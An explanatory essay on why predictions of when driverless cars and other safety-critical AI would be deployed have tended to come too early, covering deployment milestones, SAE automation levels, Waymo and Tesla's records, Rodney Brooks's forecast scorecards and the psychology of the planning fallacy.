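# Why predictions of AI deployment dates tend to be too optimistic

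## What counts as deployment, and a short history of driverless cars

A deployment forecast is a prediction of when people will be using a technology in ordinary life. The artificial intelligence forecasts that have drawn the most attention are about machines that can hurt people, mainly self-driving cars and, more recently, robots that work in homes and warehouses. Engineers call these systems safety-critical because their failure can kill or seriously injure people. Companies and researchers have predicted many different years for the arrival of driverless cars, and most of those years have passed without the cars arriving.

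Most of the evidence on whether forecasts of AI deployment dates are too early comes from cars, because engineers have worked on automated ones for about forty years. A newer set of forecasts is about robotic manipulation, which is a robot's handling of objects, such as grasping a cup, folding a shirt or pushing a plug into a socket. The robot has to locate the object, touch it in the right place with the right force, and adjust when it slips, bends or resists.

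To judge whether a forecast was too optimistic, we first need to know what it predicted. Deployment means use by paying or ordinary users in normal conditions, and much of what newspapers have announced as the arrival of self-driving cars did not meet that definition.

### Four milestones

A demonstration shows that a system can do the task at least once. The builders choose the road, the weather and the time. They can also keep other traffic away, and they can try again if the first run fails.

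In a trial with a safety driver, the car drives in ordinary traffic with a person on board whose job is to take over when the system makes a mistake. Such a trial can run for years and carry paying passengers. But because the safety driver steps in before the worst mistakes play out, nobody directly observes what would have happened without one.

In a driverless service, no one in the vehicle can take over, though people elsewhere may help. Every such service so far has been limited to an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours in which its developer or a regulator lets the system run. Such a service is the first milestone that counts as deployment, and it may have only a few dozen cars in part of one city.

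Widespread use is the hardest of the four to define. Roughly, it means that people across a country can rely on driverless cars as they now rely on taxis or their own cars. No natural threshold separates it from a limited service that keeps growing, so anyone forecasting it needs to choose one, such as a share of all trips.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes similar distinctions in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He separates the time a research idea needs to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, the rise and fall of hype, the time from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and the time a technology needs to reshape an economy. He argues that people make bad predictions because they jump from one of these scales to another. His scheme has no separate category for supervised trials, though driverless cars spent many years in them.

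The steps of a deployment can follow one another closely, as they did in San Diego in 2026 for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo was about to take the human supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. San Diego's first public riders followed on 1 September, and Waymo admitted them gradually from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, according to Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. On 14 October, as Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026), the service opened to anyone in the city with the app. A newspaper could fairly have called any of these three steps the launch, so whether a forecast of "Waymo in San Diego by August" was right would depend on which step counted.

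For national forecasts, the dates when different definitions of deployment are met can be decades apart. For example, if "there will be self-driving cars by 2020" means that a car will have driven itself down a road while engineers watched, it came true in the 1980s. If it means cars driving themselves in traffic with a safety driver ready, it was true by 1994. If it means a service that carries members of the public with nobody at the wheel, it came true in October 2020, less than three months before the deadline, when Waymo opened one in part of the Phoenix area. If it means that ordinary people in most places can travel this way, it was false in 2020 and still is in late 2026. A forecaster and a critic can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the forecast was good.

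### Driver assistance and driving within limits

The word "self-driving" is also ambiguous. Much of the industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) advises against using the word, and notes that people apply it to a car with no driver present, a car that nobody is driving at that moment, or a car in which a system does any part of the driving. In the loosest sense, a car that only keeps its lane and its distance on the motorway is self-driving, and dealers were selling such cars well before 2020.

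SAE uses numbered levels, and most disputes about dates are about two of them. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed at the same time, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The human is therefore still the driver, even when negligently inattentive, and must watch the road throughout, deal with whatever the system misses and take over immediately when necessary.

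At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within its operating domain, and a person in the driver's seat is a passenger who may be asleep. If a part fails, or the car is about to leave the domain, the system must bring the car to a stable stop without relying on anyone to step in. SAE International gives the example of a car in a city centre that suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

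On a clear motorway, a Level 2 system and a higher-level one might look identical to a passenger. They differ in who has to respond when the system cannot continue, and at Level 2 it is always the human driver. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, because a feature is not always switched on or available. The same car could park itself at Level 4 but need a driver for the whole journey home.

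A buyer or forecaster learns little from the label "Level 4" alone, because the operating domain can be almost anything. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along fixed roads, in daylight. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades, because barriers keep everything else off their path. SAE therefore asks people to state the level and the domain together. A Level 3 system that has to cope with open roads and bad weather can be harder to build than a Level 4 system, even though it may still call on a person to take over.

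Waymo's service in Los Angeles, an example of a large domain, covered 210 square miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In November 2026 the company added three places on the coast to the south, but its cars still could not take riders to or from the city's international airport, where it was negotiating for access. Its cars do serve the airport in San Antonio. So the limits of a domain are not always the limits of the technology, and SAE notes that a manufacturer may also choose a domain with revenue or risk in mind.

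A driverless car can still rely on human help. When it meets a situation it cannot handle, it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises or instructs it. For example, a car might stop in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the steering and braking. If the person steered and braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

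The levels do not correspond to the four milestones. Under SAE International's definition, a level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and no test or set of tests can establish it conclusively. A prototype that its makers intend for Level 4 is therefore a Level 4 system from its first day on the road, even if a test driver sits at the wheel and intervenes, so a company can truthfully announce a Level 4 car without offering a driverless service.

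### From an empty autobahn to fifteen cities

The dates below are for the leading projects of their time. The distances and speeds for the German work of the 1980s and 1990s come mostly from the engineer who led it.

- 1987. Ernst Dickmanns, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had fitted a five-ton Mercedes van with cameras and computers. That summer it drove itself along more than 20 km of autobahn at up to 96 km/h, the fastest it could go, according to his timeline at Dyna Vision. The place was near Dingolfing, north-east of Munich, and Dyna Vision's *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance* describes the stretch as free of obstacles. Gizmodo Australia adds that the road had yet to open to traffic, and gives a slightly lower speed. The test licence required a person inside the van, as Lifehacker Australia recounts. This was a demonstration, and an impressive one for computers of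 that period.

- 1994. Two Mercedes saloons, one from Dickmanns's group and one from Daimler-Benz, drove on a busy three-lane motorway near Paris with guests aboard. They reached 130 km/h, followed other vehicles at a distance that varied with speed, and changed lanes by themselves once the safety driver had agreed by setting the indicator. The two cars covered more than 1,000 km on the motorways around Paris without an accident. With other people's traffic all around them, they had moved on to the supervised trial.

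- 1995. A team from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself over many intervals of the route. Dickmanns's group answered with a drive from Munich to Odense in Denmark, on which the system handled both steering and speed. By the group's count the car drove itself for about 95% of the distance attempted, and it reached roughly 180 km/h on the plains of northern Germany.

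- 2007. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its Urban Challenge, the last in a series of races that began in 2004. Cars with nobody aboard had to obey traffic rules on a closed course at a former air base in California. They were driverless, but they carried no users and met only the traffic that the organisers had put there, so the race belongs with the demonstrations. For Brooks, who had sat through a talk on Dickmanns's work twenty years earlier, this was the event that made people think of such cars as practical.

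- 2009. Google began its self-driving car project, the origin of Waymo, as Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features* notes. The project tested on public roads with safety drivers. Three years later Brooks rode in one of its cars out onto Highway 101 in California and safely back to the office.

- 2020. Waymo had been selling rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, since December 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened paid rides without them to the public there. Seen from the empty autobahn, the first driverless service that an ordinary person could pay to use had taken 33 years.

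- 2022 to 2024. Driverless rides with Waymo began in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, by the dates that the Los Angeles Times gives. The system now had to work in dense city streets as well as in wide suburban ones.

- 2026. Waymo started the year in five cities. On 24 February it let its first riders into cars in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought the number of metropolitan areas to ten, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*. It reached fourteen on 1 September. Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, with a few dozen vehicles and riders whom the company invited, as CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported.

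The number of cities served is a crude measure of progress. A new service with a few dozen cars counts the same as the one in Los Angeles, and the number stays the same when an operating domain shrinks. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents there. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега, in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers in every market where it had offered them, which were Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the two Californian regions. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, so on those roads it had gone back from a driverless service to a trial with safety drivers. The number of markets was still fifteen in December, when UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* repeated it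 and reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

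## The record of dated predictions

Carmakers, taxi companies and engineers have been predicting when driverless cars would arrive since 1939. The table below lists fourteen of these forecasts. Because many are loosely worded, the scoring is lenient. A small driverless service counts as fulfilling a forecast unless the forecaster specified something bigger, and another company's service counts if the forecast was about the technology in general. The slip is the time from the end of the predicted period to the event, rounded. If the event has not happened, the slip is measured to December 2026 and marked "so far".

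| Forecaster and date | Predicted event | Due | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM), 1939 | Autonomous vehicles | 1960 | Waymo opened the first public driverless service in 2020 | 60 years |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | The same Waymo service, in part of the Phoenix area | 3 years |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence at 16 | Late 2019 | Most families still cannot rely on driverless cars | 7 years so far |
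| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford has no such service | 5 years so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | 2021 | People still drive most of them | 5 years so far |
| GM, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise opened a small one in San Francisco in 2022 | 2½ years |
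| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None by the deadline, and a limited service in a handful of cities by 2026 | 6 years so far |
| Waymo, 2024 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both opened in 2025 | None |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | A handful of cities by late 2026 | 1 year so far |
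| Waymo, 2025 | Service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | 2026 | All five had riders by 24 February 2026 | 10 months early |
| Waymo, 2025 | One million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | More than 500,000 in early December | Due within weeks |
| Waymo, October 2026 (press report) | A fleet of 8,000 cars | End of 2026 | About 4,000 in November | Due within weeks |
| Uber, November 2026 | 2,000 robotaxis in its fleet worldwide | End of 2027 | Open | Open |
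| Musk, December 2026 | Tesla's driverless software works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Open | Open |

GM made the oldest of these promises of autonomous cars at its Futurama exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair and repeated it at the 1964 fair, as Brooks (2022) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, drawing on Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. In 2010 GM and the Chinese carmaker SAIC promised autonomous cars in Shanghai by 2030.

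Brin, a co-founder of Google, said at the signing of a Californian law on self-driving cars that one could count the remaining years on one hand. He was three years late if a service in part of one metropolitan area counts, and is nine years late so far if he meant ordinary people across the country. Urmson, who ran Google's car project, was stating in a TED talk what his team had committed itself to, so his date was partly an ambition. For GM's 2017 forecast, the length of the slip leaves out what happened afterwards. Cruise was two and a half years late, but it did open a regular service in the centre of a big American city, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) credits it with being the first to do so. GM suspended the service in late 2023, less than two years after it opened, and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

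### Tesla and Waymo since 2019

In April 2019, Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would have a million autonomous taxis on the road in 2020. Rodney Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted this and jokingly agreed to eat every one that was on the road on 31 December 2020. Tesla had none in service by that date.

In the summer of 2025, soon after Tesla opened a small pilot in Austin, Musk said its robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of the year. He named Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston as additional cities for 2025, but according to Brooks, Tesla was operating in none of them when the year ended. In October, Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which had started at 30.

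Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla had added only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often serving just their outlying areas. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them (about 15%) without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

*Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". He added that actual availability would depend on regulators, according to the German news agency dpa (2026). That condition makes the forecast about what the software can do rather than about deployment. It will be awkward to score, because it is hard to establish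 that the software works in a country that does not allow driverless cars. The nine EU countries that have approved Tesla's system so far have approved a version with a supervising driver. A well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about once in every hundred forecasts made with 99% confidence. Musk's robotaxi forecasts for 2020 and 2025 both failed.

Waymo has the best record in the table, though a mixed one. It opened in the cities it had named for 2025, and it beat its own date for the five it named for 2026. It has done much worse on volume. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and in early December dpa still reported "more than 500,000". That is an increase of about 25%, though both figures are round minimums, so the true growth may be somewhat larger. Reaching a million would have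 required two and a half times the February figure.

California's regulator publishes firmer numbers, and the state supplies most of Waymo's rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, its busiest month on record. That was 50% more than the previous September, but only about 8% above April's weekly peak. Ridership had fallen over the summer, during a first suspension of freeway rides. A second suspension followed in November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo did not say how long it would last. These figures do not suggest a doubling by the end of the year.

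Waymo's fleet target looks just as remote. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo, which then had roughly 4,000 cars, wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (InsideEVs, 2026) reports that the count was still around 4,000 in November, and gives Uber's intermediate target as 700 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Infobae describes another Waymo plan as an expansion to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. This plan is hard to score because "expansion" could include cities where Waymo only tests its cars. Waymo may have met the plan on that reading, but it has started carrying passengers in only ten new cities, all of them American.

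### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review it every January until 2050. He wanted to lower expectations that he thought absurd. Most of his forecasts give a "no earlier than" date, meaning that he predicts the event will not happen before that year. A few forecasts also have a "by" date, and he marks some events as not happening before 2050.

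A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. It counts as accurate if the event happens ten years later or never, so a forecaster can score well by choosing very late dates. Brooks's high score is therefore good evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 were wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen. In January 2022 he marked his forecast of a dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars, "no earlier than 2021", as correct but too optimistic, because nobody was building one. He also admitted to hubris in assuming that other people would take up the approaches he favoured.

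In January 2026, Rodney Brooks wrote that his 2018 predictions had held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic", even though many readers had thought him very pessimistic at the time. His assessment covers robots and rockets as well as cars, and it depends on a scoring rule for driverless taxis that many people would reject.

Brooks does not count a service as driverless if people help the cars remotely. The table shows his verdicts beside those of a scorer who allows remote assistance.

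| Brooks's forecast for US cities | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict | Verdict if remote assistance is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct | Arguable: Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major cities, over a wider area | 2025 | Correct | Correct: Waymo reached its tenth in February 2026 |
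| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Correct, called early in mid-2026 | Very probably correct: Waymo is in fifteen |
| A service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | About eight years too late |

In January 2025, eight years before the date in the last row, Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had described. Rather than mark his forecast wrong, he put it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but differ from what everyone had expected. His reasons are that people intervene remotely and that Waymo's cars are less free than human drivers to choose where to stop. He has ridden in them often, and complains that they rarely drop him right at his house.

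*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. This help arguably matters in judging the predictions, because companies in 2018 were promising cars that drove themselves, and a taxi that needs paid helpers saves less money than one that does not.

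SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote assistance, unlike Brooks's current rule, which has become stricter over time. In a January 2019 note, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That wording would allow remote staff who only advise, as Waymo's do. Three years later he ruled out anyone "in the loop at a company office".

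In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed remote helpers stepped in every few miles. According to California figures that Hubbard reports, Waymo's remote team helped its cars at 161,824 stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of that year, or about one stop every 200 miles and four for every hundred rides. The count may leave out questions that a remote assistant answers while the car keeps moving, so Brooks could still be right about the total. But the cars evidently go a long way between stops where they have to wait for a person.

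In mid-2026 Brooks agreed to count remotely assisted services in his 50-city forecast, because "the world has changed out from under me". This made the forecast easier to refute, but he was confident that it would survive. He did not count them in the 2032 forecast, where doing so would have changed the verdict. For the 50-city forecast, he reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then multiply by five in 2027. Waymo instead tripled to fifteen, so reaching fifty would take only slightly more than another tripling. This weakens his argument, though adding 35 cities in one year still looks out of reach.

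### Testing for a systematic error

Errors are systematic if they tend to go in the same direction. The usual test uses the signed error, which is the actual date minus the predicted one. If someone makes one forecast that comes true three years late (+3) and another that comes true three years early (−3), the average size of their errors is three years but their average signed error is zero, so they are inaccurate but not biased.

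Ten of the fourteen forecasts in the first table have come true or run past their dates. Eight of the ten were late, one was on time and one was early. The size of the error is unknown for half of them because the event has not happened yet, which statisticians call censoring. Lyft's forecast, for example, is at least five years late, and the delay will grow until most Lyft rides are self-driving.

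Scoring only the forecasts that have come true understates the typical delay, because it leaves out most of the forecasts that slipped furthest. The five fulfilled forecasts have a median slip of two and a half years. If we include the five unfulfilled ones at their minimum values, the median of all ten is four years. Those values can only rise, so the true median is at least four years.

Nobody chose these ten predictions at random, so we can't generalize from them to all forecasters. People remember Musk's million robotaxis because the number was so large and the result was zero. Any list of forecasts whose dates have passed also over-represents people who gave short dates. An engineer who said in 2017 that driverless taxis would be common by 2040 can't yet be proved too optimistic, so that forecast can't appear among the failures.

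Brooks has a better sample because he copied it in 2017 from a website that tracked industry leaders' predictions, before anyone could know how most of them would turn out. In January 2022 he counted 23 predictions. Seventeen were already due, including one that Audi would reach full autonomy by 2017, and none had happened. His January 2026 count lists 20 predictions rather than 23. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had happened, even late. His strictness about remote assistance may explain some of these results. A more generous scorer might count some predictions as late rather than unfulfilled, but could hardly count any due before October 2020 as on time, because the first public driverless service opened that month.

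If each of the 18 forecasts had been as likely to be too late as too early, the chance that all 18 events would come after their predicted dates would be about 1 in 262,000. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the forecasts as independent. People in the same industry made them within a few years of each other, about the same technology, while watching one another's announcements. If the technology was harder than the industry believed, all the forecasts would fail together, so the 18 misses are closer to one large shared error than to 18 small separate ones.

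Repeated forecasts by the same person or company show whether the forecaster learns from a miss. In 1939 GM put autonomous cars 21 years away, and in 2010 it put them 20 years away. Musk's deadline for a very large or universal service was about 20 months away in April 2019, under six months away in July 2025 and at most 13 months away in December 2026. An unbiased forecaster who has missed a deadline should set the next one late enough to be right about half the time, but in both cases the new deadlines were no further away than the first had been.

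A survey avoids relying on famous people's predictions, because it asks everyone in a group the same question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, and their median prediction for when AI would drive a truck better than people was 2027. Ford and Lyft were promising far more than that for 2021. The researchers were predicting ability rather than deployment, and 2027 has not yet arrived, so their date may also prove too early. But their answer shows that not everyone shared the executives' optimism at the time.

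Executives who named a year between about 2012 and 2019, either for a first driverless service or for a very large one, were almost all too early, usually by several years, so it is fair to call their error systematic. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about everyone who has predicted a date for driverless cars, or about every kind of company forecast. Waymo, for example, has been punctual in opening the cities it named as next.

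### Forecasts that came out too late

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of a task that computers would not take over from people. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for a left turn across oncoming cars, because the driver draws on so much information at once. By 2012, Google's test cars were driving in traffic.

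*The New Division of Labor* (2004), in which Levy and Murnane argued that driving in traffic would be hard to automate, is the best-known case of the opposite error, and people often cite it to show that sceptics get AI wrong. The book gave no date, so its error can't be measured in years. Its claims about what computers could do proved wrong within a decade, partly because engineers found ways to train a system on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. It was a better guide to deployment. A taxi company that read it in 2004 and ignored driverless cars for the next fifteen years would have lost nothing by doing so.

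Brooks's 2032 date is a clearer example, because he gave both an event and a year. If remote assistance is allowed, his fourteen-year forecast was about eight years too late. That error is larger than most of the slips in the first table, even though Brooks had four decades of experience in robotics and was trying hard to be realistic. His forecast of ten Waymo cities by the end of 2026 was also too low.

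Predictions that were too pessimistic are probably more common than the record suggests. When a company promises a self-driving car for 2021 and fails to deliver it, reporters can return to the dated press release every year. People who think the same car is decades away seldom issue press releases, and often, like Levy and Murnane, they name no year.

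## Why forecasters set dates too early

Nearly all the executives who predicted dates for driverless cars in the 2010s set them too early. They may have sincerely underestimated the work, or they may have had reasons to announce an early date whatever they believed. Psychologists have studied people's tendency to underestimate how long work will take since the 1970s, mostly with tasks much smaller than building a driverless car.

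### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for DARPA. They noted that scientists and writers keep setting schedules they can't meet, even after many failures. Wishful thinking explains part of this, but people often make the same mistake even when they are penalized for it.

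Kahneman and Tversky thought that people forecast from the details of the project in front of them and neglect how long similar projects took. This leads to optimism because many things can delay a project, even if each may be unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. Adding slack to the schedule rarely fixes this, because people start from their original date and don't move far enough from it.

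Psychologists call forecasting from a project's own plan the inside view, and forecasting from the results of similar projects the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that contrasts them. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from that point. He said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but hadn't used it.

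Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the error in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by telephoning 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, as well as dates for if everything went as well as possible and as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

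| | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

Students took on average 64% longer than their best estimates, and more than half missed even their worst-case dates. The averages leave out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was larger. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so their error was mainly a consistent tendency to predict dates that were too early.

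In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about problems they had faced before.

These were students working alone, but professional teams make the same mistake. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) cites a 1970 study in which engineers forecast how long overhauls of power-station equipment would take. The engineers gave ranges they were 95% sure of, but the overhauls took longer than even the longest times in those ranges.

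### How reasonable estimates add up to an early date

A forecaster can also get a date badly wrong without any wishful thinking. Suppose a new technology must pass through five stages in sequence: a prototype, a roadworthy product, supervised trials, official permission and a first service. Each stage has a median length of 2 years, so it is equally likely to take more or less time than that.

The stage lengths in this invented example follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. A stage is then as likely to take more than four years (twice the median) as less than one (half the median). With a sigma, or measure of spread, of 0.8, a stage has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 0.9 and 4.5 years.

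| | Formula | One stage | Sum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely length | 2 × e^(−0.8²) | 1.05 years | 5.3 years |
| Median length | 2 | 2 years | 10 years |
| Expected (average) length | 2 × e^(0.8²/2) | 2.75 years | 13.8 years |

A planner who adds up the most likely length of each stage, about a year apiece, will promise the service in 5.3 years. But the expected total is 13.8 years, and if the stages are independent, the chance of finishing within 5.3 years is about 1%.

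The planner goes wrong by adding the most likely length of each stage. Adding averages gives the average of the total, but adding most likely values doesn't give the most likely total, because the distribution is lopsided. A stage that goes very well can finish at most about a year ahead of plan, since its length can't fall below zero, while a stage that goes badly can run many years over. The chance that at least one of the five stages takes more than six years, which is longer than the whole plan, is greater than one in three. Adding the medians is also too optimistic, because it gives 10 years when the real median of the total is between 12 and 13.

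The error grows with the uncertainty of the stages. If sigma is 0.4 rather than 0.8, the most likely lengths add up to 8.5 years and the expected total is 10.8. So this mistake matters little when building ordinary houses, but a lot when building a machine that nobody has built before.

The thesis forecasts had a similar shape. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimates, some finished very late, and almost nobody finished much earlier than estimated. That doesn't prove that people forecast by adding up the most likely length of each part. If they did, we might expect thinking about surprises to make them more cautious. But in an experiment MacDonald describes, neither listing possible surprises nor estimating each part separately significantly changed people's forecasts of how long it would take to assemble a computer stand.

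### Brooks's four time scales

Forecasters can also go wrong by jumping between Rodney Brooks's four time scales, because each has its own speed. Brooks gives these typical figures:

- Research: ten to twenty years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Neural networks date from 1943, but only in 2012 did they overtake other methods of labelling images.
- Hype: often very fast. Advertisements for "AI agents" went from nowhere to the sides of San Francisco's buses within about a year.
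- Deployment at scale: typically 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy: more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

Brooks writes that once an idea works in the laboratory, a major improvement often arrives every six months or so. People who see this pace expect deployment to be equally fast. The timing of the self-driving car forecasts fits this explanation, since Google, Ford, Lyft and GM made most of their promises in the five years after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

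In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own career. At a conference in 1985, he and two researchers from Toulouse independently presented the same idea for robots that make maps. When a robot recognises a place it has already visited, it can work out how far its position estimate has drifted and correct the map. Hundreds of people worked on the idea over the next twenty years, and it took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

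Brooks chose these examples himself, so they can't show how often technologies spread slowly. ChatGPT is an obvious counterexample. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake but offered no figures.

Brooks could answer that the research behind ChatGPT took decades, and that a person trying a free website isn't the same as a company rebuilding its business around it, but these answers narrow his claim. Software can spread in months if people already own the device it runs on, can try it for free, and lose little when it is wrong. None of this is true of a driverless taxi service, which needs thousands of cars and can kill someone when it makes a mistake. ChatGPT's rapid spread refutes Brooks's 20 years as a general rule for software,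 but it gives little reason to expect driverless cars to spread quickly.

### What forecasters gain from an early date

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks psychologists overemphasize honest error. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), he argues that planners often deliberately distort their forecasts to get projects approved, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

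Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated in 2003 whether forecasters are honestly optimistic or deliberately distort their forecasts, and they ended up agreeing that both causes matter. Honest optimism explains most of the error when little depends on a forecast, as in most laboratory experiments, but deliberate distortion probably matters more when a project needs billions of dollars or a chief executive badly wants it.

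A start-up that promises a driverless car in three years will find it easier to raise money than one that promises it in fifteen. Good engineers would rather join a company that is about to succeed, and shareholders pay more for profits they expect soon.

Investors can also produce this bias without anyone lying. Suppose ten companies make honest estimates, some too early and some too late, and investors fund the company with the earliest date. The company that survives to make headlines will then be one whose estimate was too early.

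Companies also use dates as internal targets, and some evidence suggests that this speeds up work. Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, compared with 9.1 days for students with a two-week deadline. In one of MacDonald's experiments, people solving anagrams predicted shorter times when she offered a prize for speed, and they also worked faster. So a manager may have a good reason to set a date that the team will probably miss, but that date is a bad forecast if the manager repeats it to a journalist.

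One way to test whether forecasters are sincere is to see whether they become more careful when they know that someone will check their predictions. Buehler and colleagues told some students that their study would compare predictions with results, and told others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic, which suggests that they meant what they said. On average, the students were 74% confident of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

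If people with no stake predicted dates as early as the executives did, we wouldn't need insincerity to explain the executives' dates, but the evidence suggests that they predict later ones. In the last of their studies, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 observers to predict when other students would finish the computer assignment. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, which was too pessimistic. Likewise, the researchers Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 were more cautious about self-driving trucks than Ford and Lyft were about self-driving cars.

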